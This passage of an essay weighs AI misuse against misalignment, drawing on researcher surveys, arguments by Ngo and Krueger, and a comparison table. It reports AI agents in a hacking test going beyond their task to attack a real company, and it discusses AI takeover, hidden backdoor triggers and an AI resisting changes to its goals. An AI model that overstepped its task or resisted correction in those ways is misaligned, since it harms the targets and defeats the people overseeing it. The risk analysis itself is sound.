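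People had set the agents to work on hacking, but nobody told them to attack a real company, so the attack wasn't misuse. It fits Davidson's worry that training for success can produce systems that put too much weight on completing the task. It also weakens the common view that misuse is a practical problem and misalignment only a theoretical one.

But the incident doesn't show that misalignment is more severe than misuse. METR did not find that the agents wanted to rule anyone, and the criminal who used AI to break into nine Mexican government agencies harmed a similar kind of target. The skills that made the agents dangerous would be just as useful to a person who could direct them. If anything, the incident shows how much a malicious person could do with several hundred cooperating agents if they followed his orders as diligently as these agents pursued their test.

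Hugging Face also needed much the same defences against these agents as it would have needed against criminals. Ngo (2024), in the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, had argued that the distinction between misuse and misalignment is not very useful because the defences are so similar. Once AI systems can act on their own, someone misuses one by giving it a task, and from then on the two cases look alike. Monitoring users is much like monitoring AI systems. Looking for a hidden trigger that someone planted in a model is much like looking for a model that plans to change its behaviour later.

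Ngo, who did this research at OpenAI, prefers the term "misaligned coalition" for any group of people and AI systems that tries to grab power illegitimately. He thinks that for most purposes outsiders don't need to know who is in charge of the coalition, and he would rather ask how large it is. Terrorists with an open-weight model and a state with a secret weapons programme could both "misuse" AI to make a disease, but open models might help defenders against the state while arming the terrorists.

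This argument is convincing about detection and defence, but less so about prevention, where the remedies still differ. It is also less convincing about severity. If the coalition wins, who is in charge matters very much, because a human ruler and an AI system might do quite different things with the world.

In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) objects to the related distinction between accidents and misuse. He thinks most of the existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. In his view, calling the result an accident excuses them too easily, and calling it misuse suggests a supervillain. Several people replied that "accident" need not excuse anyone, since companies are routinely blamed for industrial accidents.

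One reply gives a useful rule for borderline cases. If someone tries to become dictator with AI but fails to align it, the resulting catastrophe counts as an accident of misalignment, even if he was malicious, because his intentions made no difference to the outcome. Krueger is right that the same reckless competition could lead to either misuse or misalignment, so people can try to reduce that competition without first deciding which would be worse.

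### What researchers think

The survey that covers this comparison most directly is now old. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett questioned prominent researchers in AI safety and governance for *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). Of the 135 people they approached, 75 replied. This is probably the survey from which Martin's work on misuse scenarios began, although it took place in 2020, not 2019.

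The researchers were asked to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to be the cause. Three scenarios involved AI systems with the wrong goals, one was a war between humans, made worse by AI, and one was intentional misuse outside such a war. The median estimate for each of these five was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. The published summary doesn't give separate medians for misuse and war.

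The average estimate for each of the five scenarios was between 15% and 18%. Averages, unlike medians, can be added, so the total is 30% to 36% for misuse and war and 45% to 54% for the three kinds of misalignment. The respondents therefore considered misalignment more likely, but by less than two to one. Some of the wars they had in mind would involve governments rather than one malicious person.

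The respondents were also very unsure, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* points out that these people had chosen careers in AI safety and governance, so they were more worried than AI experts in general. It reports a median chance of about 10% for an AI-related catastrophe. If misuse accounted for a tenth of that, the chance of a catastrophe from misuse would be about 1%, though multiplying two medians this way is very rough.

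A much larger and more recent survey gives a different impression. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed replies from 4,260 AI researchers, collected in the summer of 2024. They asked each researcher what one thing worried them most. Malicious use was the most common answer (10.6%), ahead of alignment and control (4.0%), power concentration (3.9%) and existential risk (3%).

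But these researchers could worry most about malicious use without thinking it the most likely way for humanity to end. Many probably had fraud or propaganda in mind. Fewer than 8% of those invited took part in their survey. The two surveys are compatible if misuse does more harm in ordinary life and misalignment is more likely to do the worst harm. Neither survey measures severity, because neither included a question about which would be worse if it happened.

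Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied the reasons behind such opinions in *Why They Disagree*, which first appeared in December 2025. They used language models to break down guests' arguments on the Lex Fridman podcast into facts, forecasts, definitions, causal claims and values. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The guests differed mainly in their forecasts and causal beliefs, and much less in their values.

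For example, the AI scientist Yann LeCun expects personal AI assistants to block manipulation by other AI systems, and expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable, compares permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine. Both consider human extinction unacceptable. Koçak and colleagues didn't compare misuse with misalignment, and podcast guests aren't a random sample, but the finding suggests that better evidence could narrow the disagreement about likelihood. Better evidence might help less with Davidson's question, because people also have to decide what makes a future good.

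### Likelihood, severity, warning and reversibility

The table compares the two routes of misuse with a takeover by a misaligned system. Its last column shows how much each comparison is based on evidence.

| | Attack by a malicious person | Seizure of power by a person | Takeover by a misaligned system | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Attempts fairly likely, extinction very unlikely | Depends on AI that is powerful and obedient | Depends on AI that is powerful and disobedient | Evidence about small incidents, judgement about large ones |
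| Severity | Usually leaves survivors who can rebuild | From mild rule to something worse than extinction | From decent rule to extinction | Judgement |
| Warning | Little before an attack, but failures teach defenders | Years if armies must automate first, little if loyalties are secret | Small incidents, unless systems learn to hide their aims | Some evidence |
| Reversibility | Good if enough people survive | Possible while rivals remain or the ruler can relent | Possible while people can still switch it off | History for human rulers, judgement for AI |

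An attack by a lone person would probably be less severe than one by a misaligned superintelligence, which would have more ways to carry its attack through. This is a judgement, since no superintelligence has ever existed, but it assumes little beyond the system being as capable as the term implies.

The claim that misuse is less severe than a misaligned system is much less certain when a person controls an obedient superintelligence. That person would have the same power as a misaligned system of equal ability, so severity would depend on what each wanted. Nobody has evidence about the aims of a future superintelligence, and the evidence about human tyrants comes from people who still needed followers.

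Warning time does not clearly make either misuse or a misaligned system the more severe threat. According to OpenAI's report on the July incident, the company discovered only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents had probably carried it out. The delay did little lasting harm, but a week could matter a great deal with a more capable system. However, the agents left records that investigators could study, while people plotting a coup usually try to avoid leaving any.

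A human takeover might be somewhat easier to reverse than one by a misaligned AI. A ruler can lose his nerve, listen to an argument or decide to give up power, as Juan Carlos did in Spain. An AI system that pursued a fixed goal would have a reason to stop anyone, including itself, from changing that goal. But a ruler could also prevent a change of course by ordering his own AI to ignore him if he ever changed his mind.
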